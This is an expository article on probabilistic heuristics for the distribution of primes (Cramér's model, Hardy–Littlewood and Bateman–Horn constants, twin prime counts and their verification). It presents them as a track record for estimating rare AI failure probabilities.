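# How accurate probabilistic heuristics have been in analytic number theory, and what that says about estimating AI failure rates

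## Prime numbers and the presumption of independence

A prime number is a whole number greater than 1 whose only divisors are 1 and itself, such as 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11. Analytic number theory uses the tools of calculus to study how the primes are spread among the other numbers. Many of its best-known questions are still open, yet mathematicians often hold confident and very precise opinions about the answers, based on probabilistic heuristics. A *probabilistic heuristic* estimates a fixed mathematical quantity by treating its parts as random events. For example, the number 10,007 is either prime or not, but a heuristic treats it as having some chance of being prime. Mathematicians can then use a computer to compare the estimate with an exact count.

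Researchers at the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety nonprofit, hope to use the same kind of reasoning to estimate the probability of failures too rare for testing to catch. This reasoning has a long record in number theory by which we can judge it.

### How common primes are

Primes become rarer as numbers grow. In 1896, Jacques Hadamard and Charles-Jean de la Vallée Poussin proved the *prime number theorem*, which gives the rate. The number of primes up to x, written π(x), is approximately x/log x, where log is the natural logarithm and the ratio of the two quantities tends to 1 as x grows. Near x, about one number in log x is prime, which is one in 14 near a million and one in 21 near a billion.

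The formula x/log x is crude, because it applies the density at the end of the range to the whole range, and primes are denser lower down. It is better to add up the density point by point, which gives the logarithmic integral:

$$\mathrm{li}(x) = \int_0^x \frac{dt}{\log t}$$

(The integrand is unbounded near t = 1, and a standard convention cancels the contributions from the two sides against each other. Starting the integral at 2 avoids the problem and changes the total by about 1.) A prediction built this way is in *integral form*. The *residual* of a prediction is the actual count minus the predicted count.

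| x | Primes up to x | x/log x | li(x) | Residual of li(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10³ | 168 | 145 | 178 | −10 |
| 10⁶ | 78,498 | 72,382 | 78,628 | −130 |
| 10⁹ | 50,847,534 | 48,254,942 | 50,849,235 | −1,701 |
| 10¹² | 37,607,912,018 | 36,191,206,825 | 37,607,950,281 | −38,263 |

At 10¹² the crude formula is almost 4% too low, while li(x) is off by about one part in a million.

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) sketches how to arrive at the density 1/log x without the proof. A number x is prime when no smaller prime divides it. A prime p divides one number in p, so the chance that it does not divide x is 1 − 1/p. If these events are treated as independent, the density f(x) is the product of 1 − 1/p over all primes p below x. That product depends on the density of the smaller primes, so f must satisfy f′ = −f²/x. The solutions have the form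 1/(log x + c), and for large x the constant c hardly matters.

Divisibility by different primes is not really independent, though. The product of the actual factors 1 − 1/p over all primes p below a million is about 0.041, but the true density near a million is 0.072. The product is too low because a number below a million cannot have two prime factors above 1,000, so divisibility by one large prime rules out divisibility by another. Using only the primes below 1,000 is legitimate, since every composite number below a million has a prime factor below 1,000, but the product is then 0.081, about 12% too high. Franz Mertens worked out the size of such products in 1874. The equation for f gives the right form, 1/log x, even though the independence assumption is wrong in detail, because the equation forces the density to be consistent with itself.

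### The default guess, and where it breaks

All such arguments rely on the *presumption of independence*. If we can estimate the probabilities of two events but know nothing about how the events are related, we estimate the probability that both occur by multiplying the two probabilities. Similarly, for two quantities X and Y, we estimate the average of XY as the average of X times the average of Y. These estimates are provisional, and we have to revise them if we find a link.

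Christiano and colleagues take the presumption of independence from the mathematician Terence Tao, who in 2012 called it the "basic" heuristic. Tao's "advanced" heuristic first accounts for every known dependence, then treats what remains as independent.

Twin primes, pairs such as 17 and 19 that differ by 2, show the need for the second version. By the basic heuristic, x and x + 2 are both prime with probability 1/log² x. Adding this up over all x below a billion gives 2,594,294 expected pairs. The true number is 3,424,506 (Caldwell, 2021, *An Amazing Prime Heuristic*), so the estimate has the correct order of magnitude but is about a quarter too low.

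This argument doesn't depend on the gap being 2, so applying it to pairs (x, x + 1) again gives an expected number of about 2.59 million. The true number is one, the pair (2, 3), because one of any two consecutive numbers is even.

Evenness also explains most of the error for twin primes, but here ignoring it makes the estimate too low. If x is an odd prime, then x + 2 is also odd, and an odd number is twice as likely to be prime as a number picked at random. The advanced heuristic therefore doubles the estimate, then lowers it somewhat to account for divisibility by 3, 5, 7 and larger primes. The net effect is to multiply the estimate by about 1.32, which is twice the *twin prime constant*.

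In 1936 the Swedish mathematician Harald Cramér expressed the basic heuristic as a random set of whole numbers. *Cramér's model* includes each integer n from 3 upwards with probability 1/log n, independently of all the others. (It leaves out 2 because 1/log 2 is greater than 1.) The average number of members up to x is close to li(x), in line with the prime number theorem. Whatever holds for the random set with probability 1 becomes a conjecture about the primes. Cramér used the model to guess how long the gaps between consecutive primes can get.

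The model has an obvious flaw, because even numbers are as likely to be in the set as odd ones of similar size, so with probability 1 the set contains infinitely many consecutive pairs. It is still surprisingly useful. Christiano and colleagues sampled from the 105 pages that Wikipedia files under unsolved problems in number theory, and estimated that they could find a convincing probabilistic heuristic for more than 75% of the conjectures. Cramér's model alone justified about 30%. They warn against taking these figures too seriously, since they were judging their own arguments and had no formal rule for what counts as a good one. The survey also measures only how often a heuristic is available, not how often it is right.

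### Two ways to be wrong

An estimate of this kind can be wrong for two reasons. *Chance error* is the random variation that a heuristic allows for even when its assumptions hold. For example, 100 tosses of a fair coin give 50 heads on average, but the actual count can differ. *Structural error* comes from a dependence that the heuristic left out. Christiano and colleagues call the first "chance" and the second "defeasibility", meaning that a later argument can overturn the estimate.

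Twin primes between 10,000 and 10,100 illustrate how chance can move the actual count away from a heuristic estimate. For each of the hundred values of x from 10,001 to 10,100, the basic heuristic gives a probability of about 1 in 85 that x and x + 2 are both prime, so the expected number of pairs is 1.2. There are actually four, starting at 10,007, 10,037, 10,067 and 10,091, so the residual is +2.8.

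The residual of 2.8 is large or small relative to the *standard deviation*, the typical distance between a random outcome and its average. For a count of independent events with probabilities p, the standard deviation is the square root of the sum of p(1 − p), which for rare events is nearly the square root of the expected count. Here it is 1.1, so the residual is 2.6 standard deviations, and a count of four or more would occur about 3% of the time. Including the factor of 1.32 raises the expected count to 1.6 and the chance of four or more to 7%. This evidence alone is not enough to tell chance from a link missing from the estimate.

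Over a longer range, the error is clearly too large to be chance. Below a billion, the basic heuristic has a residual of +830,212 pairs, more than 500 times its standard deviation of about 1,600. Chance error grows only like the square root of the count, and a residual of about that magnitude has *square-root size*. Leaving out a dependence like the one between twin primes shifts the count by a fixed proportion, so a long enough range will always reveal the error.

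A heuristic is *calibrated* if its stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Averaged over all x below a billion, the basic heuristic gives x and x + 2 a 0.26% probability of both being prime, but they are both prime for 0.34% of x. The heuristic is therefore badly calibrated on twin primes. It is far worse on pairs (x, x + 1), which are both prime only when x = 2.

The probabilities that the heuristic supplies don't reveal any of this trouble. Under the heuristic, the expected number of pairs (x, x + 1) with both members prime grows without limit, and if each pair is an independent event, then infinitely many such pairs occur with probability 1. That conclusion is false. Caldwell gives another example. Adding up 1/log(3ⁿ − 1) over all n implies infinitely many primes of the form 3ⁿ − 1, but every such number is even, and only the first, 2, is prime.

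The probability of 1 is conditional on the events being independent. The calculation leaves out the chance that they are not, so that chance has to be estimated separately. The twin prime conjecture holds that there are infinitely many twin primes. If a mathematician thinks there is a 2% chance that some unnoticed link makes them run out, that mathematician can be at most 98% confident in the conjecture, whatever the heuristic gives. A record of past successes and failures is one of the few sources for an estimate like that 2%.

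### Why number theory makes a good test

In most sciences, estimation methods are hard to evaluate because models have adjustable parameters and the data contain errors. A close fit may only reflect good tuning.

Predictions about primes have no such slack. The factor of 1.32 for twin primes comes from a calculation about divisibility, not from counts of twin primes. The counts are also exact. There are 1,177,209,242,304 twin prime pairs below 10¹⁵, and any correct program will find the same number, so any difference between the prediction and the count is the heuristic's error. G. H. Hardy and J. E. Littlewood published their formula for twin primes in 1923, long before electronic computers could count that far, and asked other mathematicians to check it because they had no proof. Each extension of the tables since then has tested the formula on numbers that were not used to derive it.

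A heuristic like this also differs from extrapolation, as Christiano and colleagues stress. Counting twin primes up to a billion and extending the curve relies only on the observed pattern, whereas the heuristic gives a reason to expect the count, unless some structure has escaped notice. Caldwell devotes a chapter to successful predictions but still cautions that heuristics "sometimes fail for even the most cautious of users".

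### What mathematicians have proved about prime pairs

Mathematicians have proved far less than the heuristics predict. The twin prime conjecture remains open, but they have proved that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within some fixed distance of each other. Recent work has focused on reducing that distance.

Yitang Zhang proved the first such bound, 70,000,000, in 2013. The collaborative project Polymath8 reduced it to 4,680, and James Maynard then reached 600 with a new method that Tao developed independently. A second phase of Polymath8 lowered the bound to 246 in 2014, and it stayed there for twelve years.

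The bound on gaps between primes then fell several times within a week. Stadlmann's *Bounded gaps between primes* (2026) lowered it to 240 on 31 August. On 3 September, Charton, Hong and colleagues built on that work in *A new bound for small gaps between primes* to prove 212, and the AI company Anthropic followed with 188. OpenAI's *Improved short gaps between primes* lowered the bound to 186 the next day, with a proof by the model GPT-6 Astra. The same model, prompted by the mathematician Romyar Sharifi, reached 182 in the manuscript *Prime gaps at most 182* (2026), also dated 4 September.

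These proofs share a plan, which begins with the divisibility test that ruled out the pairs (x, x + 1). A pattern of k numbers, such as (0, 2, 6), can be shifted by adding n to each number. The pattern is *admissible* if, for every prime p, at least one remainder on division by p does not occur among its members. The pattern (0, 1) fails for p = 2, because one member is always even, and (0, 2, 4) fails for p = 3. The pattern (0, 2) is admissible.

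Lewulis (2026) describes the next step in *Clusters of primes revisited*. The method gives each n between x and 2x a nonnegative weight that is large when the shifted numbers have few small factors, then computes the weighted average number of primes among the k shifted numbers. If the average exceeds 1, some n must have at least two primes in its pattern, and if this happens for arbitrarily large x, there are infinitely many such n. The bound on the gap is then the width of the narrowest admissible pattern with k members. Polymath8 needed k = 50, for which the width is 246. With 49 members the width is 240, so lowering the bound to 240 was the smallest possible improvement, as Stadlmann points out. OpenAI reduced k to 40, which gives a width of 186.

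A bound of 182 means that at least one of the 91 even numbers from 2 to 182 occurs infinitely often as the gap between consecutive primes, but it does not identify which.

The twin prime conjecture would need k = 2, which better optimisation will not reach. If the primes are spread evenly enough among arithmetic progressions, as the generalised Elliott–Halberstam conjecture asserts, the method reaches a bound of 6, according to MathWorld's *Bounded Gaps Between Primes*. Sieve methods, which discard numbers with small factors, cannot go lower by themselves because they cannot distinguish numbers with an odd number of prime factors from numbers with an even number. This limitation is called the *parity barrier*. Su Weijie, the OpenAI researcher who set GPT-6 Astra to work on the problem, said in an interview (韩 2026, *孪生素数间隙刷新至186！苏炜杰独家解读*) that others would probably beat 186 soon, but that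 the parity barrier is a structural difficulty that finer numerical work will not remove.

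## How to derive a prediction and its constant

The factor of 1.32 for twin primes comes from a method that works for many other patterns. The method is to start with the guess that treats the numbers in the pattern as independent, find the correction for the dependence that each prime p creates between them, multiply these corrections into one constant, and then add up the corrected density over the range.

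### Local factors for twin primes

If n and n + 2 were prime independently, both would be prime with probability 1/log² n. This estimate already accounts for some of the effect of divisibility, since 1/log n is the average chance that a number near n is not divisible by any smaller prime. The correction should therefore measure only how the pair n, n + 2 differs from two numbers picked separately.

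For a prime p, the *local factor* is the chance that p divides neither n nor n + 2, divided by the chance that p divides neither of two unrelated numbers.

For p = 2, both members of the pair are odd half the time. Two unrelated numbers are both odd a quarter of the time, so the local factor is 2.

For p = 3, if n leaves remainder 0, then 3 divides n, and if n leaves remainder 1, then 3 divides n + 2. Only remainder 2 avoids both, so the chance that 3 divides neither number is 1/3. For two independent numbers, that chance is (2/3)² = 4/9. The local factor is (1/3)/(4/9) = 3/4, so divisibility by 3 makes twin primes rarer than they would be if n and n + 2 were independent. The chance is lower for n and n + 2 because they can never both be multiples of 3, so the cases where 3 divides one or the other don't overlap.

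Every larger prime works like 3. Two of the p possible remainders are bad, so the local factor is

$$\frac{1-2/p}{(1-1/p)^2} = \frac{p(p-2)}{(p-1)^2} = 1-\frac{1}{(p-1)^2}.$$

| p | True chance | Independent chance | Local factor | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 4/9 | 3/4 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 3/5 | 16/25 | 15/16 | 1.40625 |
| 7 | 5/7 | 36/49 | 35/36 | 1.36719 |
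| 11 | 9/11 | 100/121 | 99/100 | 1.35352 |
| 13 | 11/13 | 144/169 | 143/144 | 1.34412 |

The product over all primes is the constant for twin primes, 1.3203236. Mathematicians usually set aside the factor of 2 and call the rest the *twin prime constant*:

$$C_2 = \prod_{p>2}\left(1-\frac{1}{(p-1)^2}\right) = 0.6601618\ldots$$

### Why the factors multiply

For small primes, multiplying the factors is exact. Among any 30 consecutive values of n, each combination of remainders on division by 2, 3 and 5 occurs exactly once, so the three conditions are independent. The number of safe values is 1 × 1 × 3 = 3, and they are the n that leave remainder 11, 17 or 29 on division by 30.

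The guesswork begins with primes that are large compared with the range. The 12% error in the product of 1 − 1/p over the primes up to √x would grow to about 26% if it entered twice, once for each member of the pair. Taking the ratio avoids this. We treat large primes as independent in both the top and the bottom of each local factor and assume that the resulting errors cancel, though nobody has proved that they do.

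Jones and Zvonkin (2021), in *Block designs and prime values of polynomials*, acknowledge that they have no deep reason for treating the values in a pattern as independent once the constant is included. They rely on the many experiments that agree with the result. The analogous recipe for polynomials over finite fields sometimes fails. They also warn against reading a local factor as a conditional probability, since it can exceed 1, as it does for p = 2.

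The product for twin primes settles down quickly. Taking logarithms and expanding in powers of 1/p shows why:

$$\log\frac{1-2/p}{(1-1/p)^2} = -\sum_{j\ge 2}\frac{2^j-2}{j\,p^j}$$

The j = 1 term is missing because the contributions of the two bad remainders and the two unrelated numbers cancel. The first nonzero term is −1/p², and the sum of 1/p² over the primes converges. Multiplying over all primes up to a million gives the constant to about seven digits. To get more digits, Caldwell rewrites the sums of 1/p^j in terms of the Riemann zeta function, 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + …, which computers can evaluate quickly. John Wrench had calculated C₂ to 42 decimal places by 1961.

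### Integrating, and what each step adds

The last step is to add up the corrected density. The predicted number of twin prime pairs up to x is

$$2C_2\int_2^x\frac{dt}{(\log t)^2}.$$

This is the integral form of the prediction. Many textbooks also give the simpler *leading-order form*, 2C₂x/(log x)², which is the counterpart of x/log x for single primes. The ratio of the two forms tends to 1 as x grows.

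The integral needs no special software, because integration by parts turns it into the logarithmic integral from the prime number theorem:

$$\int_2^x\frac{dt}{(\log t)^2} = \mathrm{li}(x)-\frac{x}{\log x}+1.84$$

For x = 10¹⁰, li(x) is 455,055,615 and x/log x is 434,294,482. The integral of 1/(log t)² from 2 to x is their difference plus about 2, or 20,761,135. Multiplying it by 1.3203236 gives a prediction of 27,411,417 twin prime pairs. Caldwell lists 27,412,679 actual pairs up to x.

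| Estimate of twin prime pairs up to 10¹⁰ | Value | Residual | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence, leading-order form | 18,861,170 | +8,551,509 | 31.2% |
| Independence, integral form | 20,761,135 | +6,651,544 | 24.3% |
| With the constant, leading-order form | 24,902,848 | +2,509,831 | 9.2% |
| With the constant, integral form | 27,411,417 | +1,262 | 0.005% |

The constant and the integral repair different kinds of error. Without the constant, the shortfall stays at about 24% however far the count goes. The leading-order form leaves out no dependence. Its error is purely a matter of calculation, and it shrinks as x grows, because

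$$\int_2^x\frac{dt}{(\log t)^2} \approx \frac{x}{(\log x)^2}\left(1+\frac{2}{\log x}+\frac{6}{(\log x)^2}+\cdots\right).$$

The error in the leading-order form shrinks very slowly as x grows. It is about 2/log x of the total, so halving it requires squaring x. Even at 10¹⁰⁰ the form would be almost 1% too low. Someone who used it to test the heuristic at 10¹⁰ would find a 9% error and might conclude that the heuristic had missed a dependence, when the heuristic is fine and the error comes from the approximation.

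### The Hardy–Littlewood formula for patterns of primes

Hardy and Littlewood derived their 1923 predictions with the circle method, which expresses the number of solutions of an equation as an integral around a circle. They did not treat primes as random, and remarked that "Probability is not a notion of pure mathematics, but of philosophy or physics". The circle method is much harder than the argument from remainders, but it gives the same formulas.

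Their formula for patterns covers twin primes as a special case. Let h₁, …, h_k be distinct whole numbers. For each prime p, let ν(p) be the number of different remainders that h₁, …, h_k leave on division by p. If the pattern is admissible, the predicted number of n up to x for which n + h₁, …, n + h_k are all prime is

$$\prod_p\frac{1-\nu(p)/p}{(1-1/p)^k}\;\int_2^x\frac{dt}{(\log t)^k}.$$

For each prime p, n must avoid ν(p) remainders modulo p. For the pattern (0, 2, 6), ν(2) = 1, ν(3) = 2 and ν(p) = 3 for every larger prime. The first four local factors are 4, 9/8, 25/32 and 49/54, and the full constant is 2.858. The constant is zero exactly when the pattern is inadmissible. For (0, 2, 4), for example, the local factor at 3 is zero, and the only prime triple with this pattern is 3, 5, 7.

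Local factors also explain why some gaps are more common than others. If two primes differ by 6, then 3 divides both numbers or neither, so there is only one bad remainder on division by 3 instead of two. The local factor at 3 is 3/2 instead of 3/4, and the formula predicts twice as many pairs as for twin primes. Caldwell counts 6,849,047 such pairs below a billion against 3,424,506 twin prime pairs, a ratio of 2.00001. For a difference of 210 = 2 × 3 × 5 × 7, the predicted ratio is 2 × 4/3 × 6/5 = 3.2, and the counts give 3.19999. (These counts include pairs with other primes in between.)

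### Counting Goldbach representations

Goldbach's conjecture holds that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Hardy and Littlewood predicted the number of ways to write an even number N as such a sum. Each way is a pair of numbers, n and N − n, that are both prime.

If an odd prime p does not divide N, there are two bad remainders, as for twin primes. If p does divide N, then p divides both n and N − n or neither, so there is only one bad remainder, and the local factor rises by a ratio of (p − 1)/(p − 2). The predicted number of representations is

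$$r(N)\approx 2C_2\prod_{\substack{p\mid N\\ p>2}}\frac{p-1}{p-2}\;\int_2^{N-2}\frac{dt}{\log t\,\log(N-t)},$$

where the product runs over the odd primes that divide N. The formula counts 3 + 7 and 7 + 3 as different representations.

The only odd prime divisor of N = 1,000,000 is 5, so the constant is 1.3203 × 4/3 = 1.7604. The integral is about 6,154, so the prediction is about 10,834 representations, and the true count is 10,804. The leading-order form, with N/(log N)² in place of the integral, gives 9,223. An even number of similar size that is a multiple of 3 should have about twice as many representations as one with no small odd factors.

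### The Bateman–Horn formula

The recipe used for twin primes and the Hardy–Littlewood patterns, which involve only expressions such as n and n + 2, also works for values of polynomials such as n² + 1. In the 1850s Viktor Bunyakovsky conjectured conditions under which one polynomial takes infinitely many prime values, and in 1958 Andrzej Schinzel extended the conjecture to several polynomials taking prime values at the same time. Neither conjecture included an estimate of how often this happens.

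In 1962 Paul Bateman and Roger Horn published a general formula for predicting how often polynomials take prime values. Horn was an undergraduate on a summer computing programme at the University of Illinois, where Bateman supervised him. *The Bateman–Horn Conjecture*, by Aletheia-Zomlefer, Fukshansky and Garcia, includes Horn's recollections of the work. He used the university's vacuum-tube computer, the ILLIAC, to list the 776 primes of the form p² + p + 1 with p a prime below 113,000. The program ran for about 400 minutes, and a desktop computer in 2013 could do the same calculation in a tenth of a second.

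The conjecture concerns k different polynomials f₁, …, f_k with whole-number coefficients. Each must have a positive leading coefficient (the number multiplying the highest power of n) and must be *irreducible*, meaning it does not factor into smaller polynomials with whole-number coefficients. No prime may divide the product f(n) = f₁(n)f₂(n)⋯f_k(n) for every n. This excludes n² + n + 2, which is irreducible but always even.

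Let Q(x) be the number of positive whole numbers n up to x for which f₁(n), …, f_k(n) are all prime. Then the conjecture is

$$Q(x)\sim\frac{C}{d_1d_2\cdots d_k}\int_2^x\frac{dt}{(\log t)^k},\qquad C=\prod_p\frac{1-\omega(p)/p}{(1-1/p)^k}.$$

The symbol ~ means that the ratio of the two sides tends to 1 as x grows. Here d_i is the degree of f_i, the highest power of n it contains, and ω(p) is how many of the p possible remainders of n on division by p make f(n) divisible by p. Setting f₁ = n and f₂ = n + 2 recovers the twin prime formula, with ω(2) = 1 and ω(p) = 2 for odd p.

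Bateman and Horn only sketched why the infinite product converges. Aletheia-Zomlefer and colleagues found no detailed proof in print, so they wrote one, which takes several pages of algebraic number theory. The predicted count remains a conjecture except for a single polynomial of degree 1.

The formula can give a sensible answer even when its conditions fail. The polynomial n² − 1 factors as (n − 1)(n + 1), so its only prime value is 3, at n = 2. Aletheia-Zomlefer and colleagues applied the formula to it. The local factors are (p − 2)/(p − 1) for odd p. Their product over the first million odd primes is 0.045, and it tends to zero as more primes are included, so the formula correctly predicts no continuing supply of primes.

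### Applying it to n² + 1

In 1912 Edmund Landau asked whether infinitely many primes have the form n² + 1, a question Leonhard Euler had raised in a letter of 1752. It is still open, but the formula predicts how many such primes there are up to a given limit.

The degree matters because n² + 1 has about twice as many digits as n. Near n = 10⁹ its values are near 10¹⁸, where about one number in 41 is prime, compared with one in 21 near 10⁹. Since log(n² + 1) is almost exactly 2 log n, the chance of a prime is 1/(2 log n) before any correction. The independent guess for n up to 10⁹ is therefore 25,424,617, half the integral of 1/log t. Aletheia-Zomlefer and colleagues list an actual count of 34,900,213, larger by a factor of 1.3727.

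To find the constant, count the remainders for which p divides n² + 1. For p = 2 there is one. For p = 3 there are none, since squares leave remainder 0 or 1 on division by 3. For p = 5 there are two, because n = 2 and n = 3 give 5 and 10. A theorem about squares settles the other odd primes. If p leaves remainder 1 on division by 4, there are two bad remainders, and if p leaves remainder 3, there are none. Writing χ(p) = 1 in the first case and χ(p) = −1 in the second, the local factor at an odd prime is

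$$\frac{1-\omega(p)/p}{1-1/p}=1-\frac{\chi(p)}{p-1}.$$

The factors at 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13 and 17 are 1, 3/2, 3/4, 7/6, 11/10, 11/12 and 15/16. Their running product is 1, 1.5, 1.125, 1.313, 1.444, 1.323 and 1.241, and it keeps moving above and below its limit of 1.3728. Multiplying half the integral by 1.3728135 gives a prediction of 34,903,256 for n up to 10⁹, which is 0.009% too high.

This product converges much more slowly than the one for twin primes. Each factor differs from 1 by about 1/p, compared with about 1/p² for twin primes, and the sum of 1/p over all primes is infinite. The product converges only because factors above 1 and factors below 1 nearly cancel, which depends on primes of the two types being about equally common. Moving more of the primes with factors above 1 to the front could change the limit or make the product grow to infinity, so the usual convention is to take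 the primes in increasing order.

There is a way around the slow convergence, which Li (2019), in *A Note on the Bateman-Horn Conjecture*, applies to the polynomial 6n² + 1 and credits to the mathematician Keith Conrad. The idea is to divide out a similar product whose value is known exactly. For n² + 1, the right one is

$$\prod_{p>2}\left(1-\frac{\chi(p)}{p}\right)^{-1}=1-\frac13+\frac15-\frac17+\cdots=\frac{\pi}{4}.$$

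Combining the two products gives

$$C=\frac{4}{\pi}\prod_{p>2}\frac{1-\chi(p)/(p-1)}{1-\chi(p)/p}.$$

Each factor now differs from 1 by only about 1/p². Stopping at p = 17 gives 1.367, within half a percent of the limit, whereas the original product at that point is 10% too low.

The polynomials n² + n + 41 and n² + n + 75 show how much the constant can matter. They have the same degree and leading coefficient, so the independent guess is nearly the same for both. But no prime below 41 divides n² + n + 41 for any n, and Euler noticed that it is prime for every n from 0 to 39. Jones and Zvonkin compare accurate values of the two constants and find that the first polynomial should produce about 10.7 times as many primes as the second.

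### Li's modified form

The Bateman–Horn formula also approximates log f(n) as d log n, where d is the degree of f. A closer approximation is d log n + log a, where a is the leading coefficient. The two are the same for n² + 1, because log 1 = 0. For 6n² + 1 at n = 10⁹, d log n is 41.4 and log 6 is 1.8, so the original formula overestimates the chance of a prime by about 4%.

Li's modified form keeps the logarithms of the actual values:

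$$Q(x)\sim C\int_{a}^x\frac{dt}{\log f_1(t)\,\log f_2(t)\cdots\log f_k(t)}$$

The constant C is the same as before. The lower limit, also written a, can be any point beyond which every polynomial is greater than 1, and is often 2. The degrees no longer appear separately because the logarithms include them. Caldwell gives this integral as a tighter estimate for small ranges.

Li tested it on 6n² + 1 and on Sophie Germain primes, which are primes p such that 2p + 1 is also prime. The Sophie Germain case uses the polynomials n and 2n + 1.

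| Pattern | n up to | Actual count | Li's form | Original form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sophie Germain primes | 10³ | 37 | 39 | 46 |
| Sophie Germain primes | 10⁶ | 7,746 | 7,811 | 8,248 |
| Sophie Germain primes | 10¹⁰ | 26,569,515 | 26,568,824 | 27,411,417 |
| 6n² + 1 | 10³ | 155 | 162 | 189 |
| 6n² + 1 | 10⁶ | 78,422 | 78,514 | 84,096 |
| 6n² + 1 | 10⁹ | 52,007,341 | 52,009,622 | 54,386,431 |

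Up to 10¹⁰, the original form overestimates the number of Sophie Germain primes by 841,902, while Li's form is off by 691. The original form predicts 27,411,417, the same number it predicts for twin prime pairs. Garcia points out in *What is... the Bateman–Horn Conjecture?* that the two patterns have the same constant, because in both cases 2 has one bad remainder and every odd prime has two. But the original form doesn't account for 2n + 1 being about twice as large as n, and larger numbers are less often prime. There are 843,164 fewer Sophie Germain primes than twin prime pairs up to 10¹⁰.

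This discrepancy does not refute the original conjecture, because log a becomes negligible next to d log n as n grows, so the ratio of the two forms tends to 1. Li suggests that the discrepancy went largely unnoticed because most numerical studies had used polynomials with leading coefficient 1. For twin primes, switching to Li's form lowers the prediction by fewer than two pairs, no matter how long the range is.

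The choice matters more when the coefficients are larger. Jones and Zvonkin needed to know how often polynomials such as 32t² + 20t + 1 are prime, because each prime value yields a block design, an arrangement of points into equal-sized groups that statisticians use to plan experiments. At t = 10⁸, ignoring the 32 would raise the estimated chance of a prime by about 9%. Jones and Zvonkin used Li's form, with constants computed from the primes up to 10⁸, and their estimates were very close to the actual counts. Li's form still has no error bound, which Li lists as remaining work.

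## How to test the constant against counts and proofs

The predictions for twin primes and other patterns have no adjustable parameters, so testing them requires only a count. For twin primes, the *measured constant* is the number of pairs up to x divided by the integral of 1/(log t)² from 2 to x. If the Hardy–Littlewood formula is right, the measured constant approaches the product of the local factors, 1.32032363, as x grows.

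### Twin primes up to 10¹⁸

In the table, the relative error is the absolute value of the residual divided by the actual count. The counts and predictions up to 10¹⁵ come from Nicely's *Enumeration to 1.6e15 of the twin primes and Brun's constant* (1999), and those for 10¹⁸ from Jones and Zvonkin's *Block designs, permutation groups and prime values of polynomials* (2023).

| Pairs up to | Actual count | Prediction | Relative error | Measured constant |
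|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 205 | 214 | 4.5% | 1.264 |
| 10⁶ | 8,169 | 8,248 | 0.97% | 1.3077 |
| 10⁸ | 440,312 | 440,368 | 0.013% | 1.32016 |
| 10¹⁰ | 27,412,679 | 27,411,417 | 0.0046% | 1.32038 |
| 10¹² | 1,870,585,220 | 1,870,559,867 | 0.0014% | 1.320342 |
| 10¹⁴ | 135,780,321,665 | 135,780,264,894 | 0.00004% | 1.3203242 |
| 10¹⁵ | 1,177,209,242,304 | 1,177,208,491,861 | 0.00006% | 1.3203245 |
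| 10¹⁸ | 808,675,888,577,436 | 808,675,901,493,606 | 0.0000016% | 1.32032361 |

Brent made a similar comparison in 1975 in *Irregularities in the distribution of primes and twin primes*, using counts up to 8 × 10¹⁰.

The count at 10¹⁸ is precise enough to test local factors one at a time. Leaving out the factor for a prime p changes the prediction by about one part in (p − 1)². For p = 101 that is 0.01%, more than 6,000 times the prediction's actual error. Even for p = 3,001 the change would be about 90 million pairs, seven times the actual error. The factors for primes above 10,000 are too close to 1 to test separately, but together they lower the prediction by about one part in 100,000, which the count also confirms.

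### How the counting was done and checked

Mathematicians can calculate the number of primes up to x without listing them, and have done so for x up to 10²⁸. Nobody knows a similar shortcut for twin primes, so a program has to find every pair.

In 1993 Thomas Nicely, a mathematician at Lynchburg College in Virginia, began using personal computers to count twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2. *Enumeration to 1e14 of the twin primes and Brun's constant* (Nicely, 1995) describes his program. It applied the sieve of Eratosthenes to blocks of about twenty million whole numbers, crossing out the multiples of every prime up to the square root of the block's largest number, and then looked for remaining numbers that differ by 2. The program also added up the reciprocals of the twin primes, (1/3 + 1/5) + (1/5 + 1/7) + (1/11 + 1/13) + …. In 1919 Viggo Brun proved that this sum is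 finite, and mathematicians call its value *Brun's constant*.

Nicely checked the running total of primes against published values of π(x). On 13 June 1994 this check showed that the total below 2 × 10¹³ was wrong. Nicely found bugs in the compiler, then restarted the whole calculation and ran each part on two machines.

In October the two machines, one of which had Intel's new Pentium processor, gave different results for the reciprocals in the first trillion numbers. A search traced the discrepancy to a single twin prime pair, 824,633,702,441 and 824,633,702,443, for which the Pentium had divided incorrectly. Nicely e-mailed other Pentium users about it on 30 October, and the news spread worldwide within days. Intel eventually admitted that nearly all of the million or more Pentiums it had made had the flaw, which affected division by certain unusual numbers. The company replaced the chips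 and took a charge of $475 million. The wrong total in June probably had the same cause, because the sieve used an instruction that relies on the processor's divider.

Nicely kept running everything twice, and by the time the count reached 1.6 × 10¹⁵ he had caught more than fifty other errors this way, most of them apparently due to faulty memory chips. His counts agreed with those of other groups wherever they overlapped.

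The longest count, to 4 × 10¹⁸, is a by-product of a search for exceptions to Goldbach's conjecture by Tomás Oliveira e Silva of the University of Aveiro, and it is less thoroughly checked. His *Goldbach conjecture verification* reports a second run only up to 4 × 10¹⁷. Beyond that, the main check compares the number of primes in each interval with an independent calculation. Small mistakes have got through. Oliveira e Silva's *Tables of values of pi(x) and of pi2(x)* warns that the twin prime counts above about 3.6 × 10¹⁷ were one too small until March 2008. *Number of twin prime pairs below 10^n*, in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, corrected its entry for 10¹⁶ in 2014, twelve years after first listing it. An error of one pair does not affect the test, because the residual at 10¹⁸ is about 13 million pairs.

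Nicely's sum of the reciprocals of twin primes provides another check on the twin prime constant, C₂. The sum converges so slowly that stopping at 10⁹ gives 1.775, about 7% too low. If the Hardy–Littlewood formula holds, the part of the sum beyond x is about 4C₂/log x. Adding this term gives 1.90216024 at 10⁹ and 1.90216058 at 10¹⁵. Between those points the sum itself grows by 0.051, but the estimated total changes by only 0.0000003. If the constant were wrong by 1%, the estimate would have changed by about 0.0005.

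### Samples far beyond any full count

A count that stops at 10¹⁸ could miss a dependence that appears slowly as numbers grow. Complete counts cannot go much further, but samples can. In *Twin Prime Statistics*, Dubner (2005) started at 10²⁰, 10²¹ and so on up to 10⁶⁰⁰, and at each starting point listed consecutive primes until there were a set number of gaps between them. Near 10ⁿ, a gap has length 2 with probability about 1.3203/log(10ⁿ), so the predicted number of twin prime pairs is this probability times the number of gaps.

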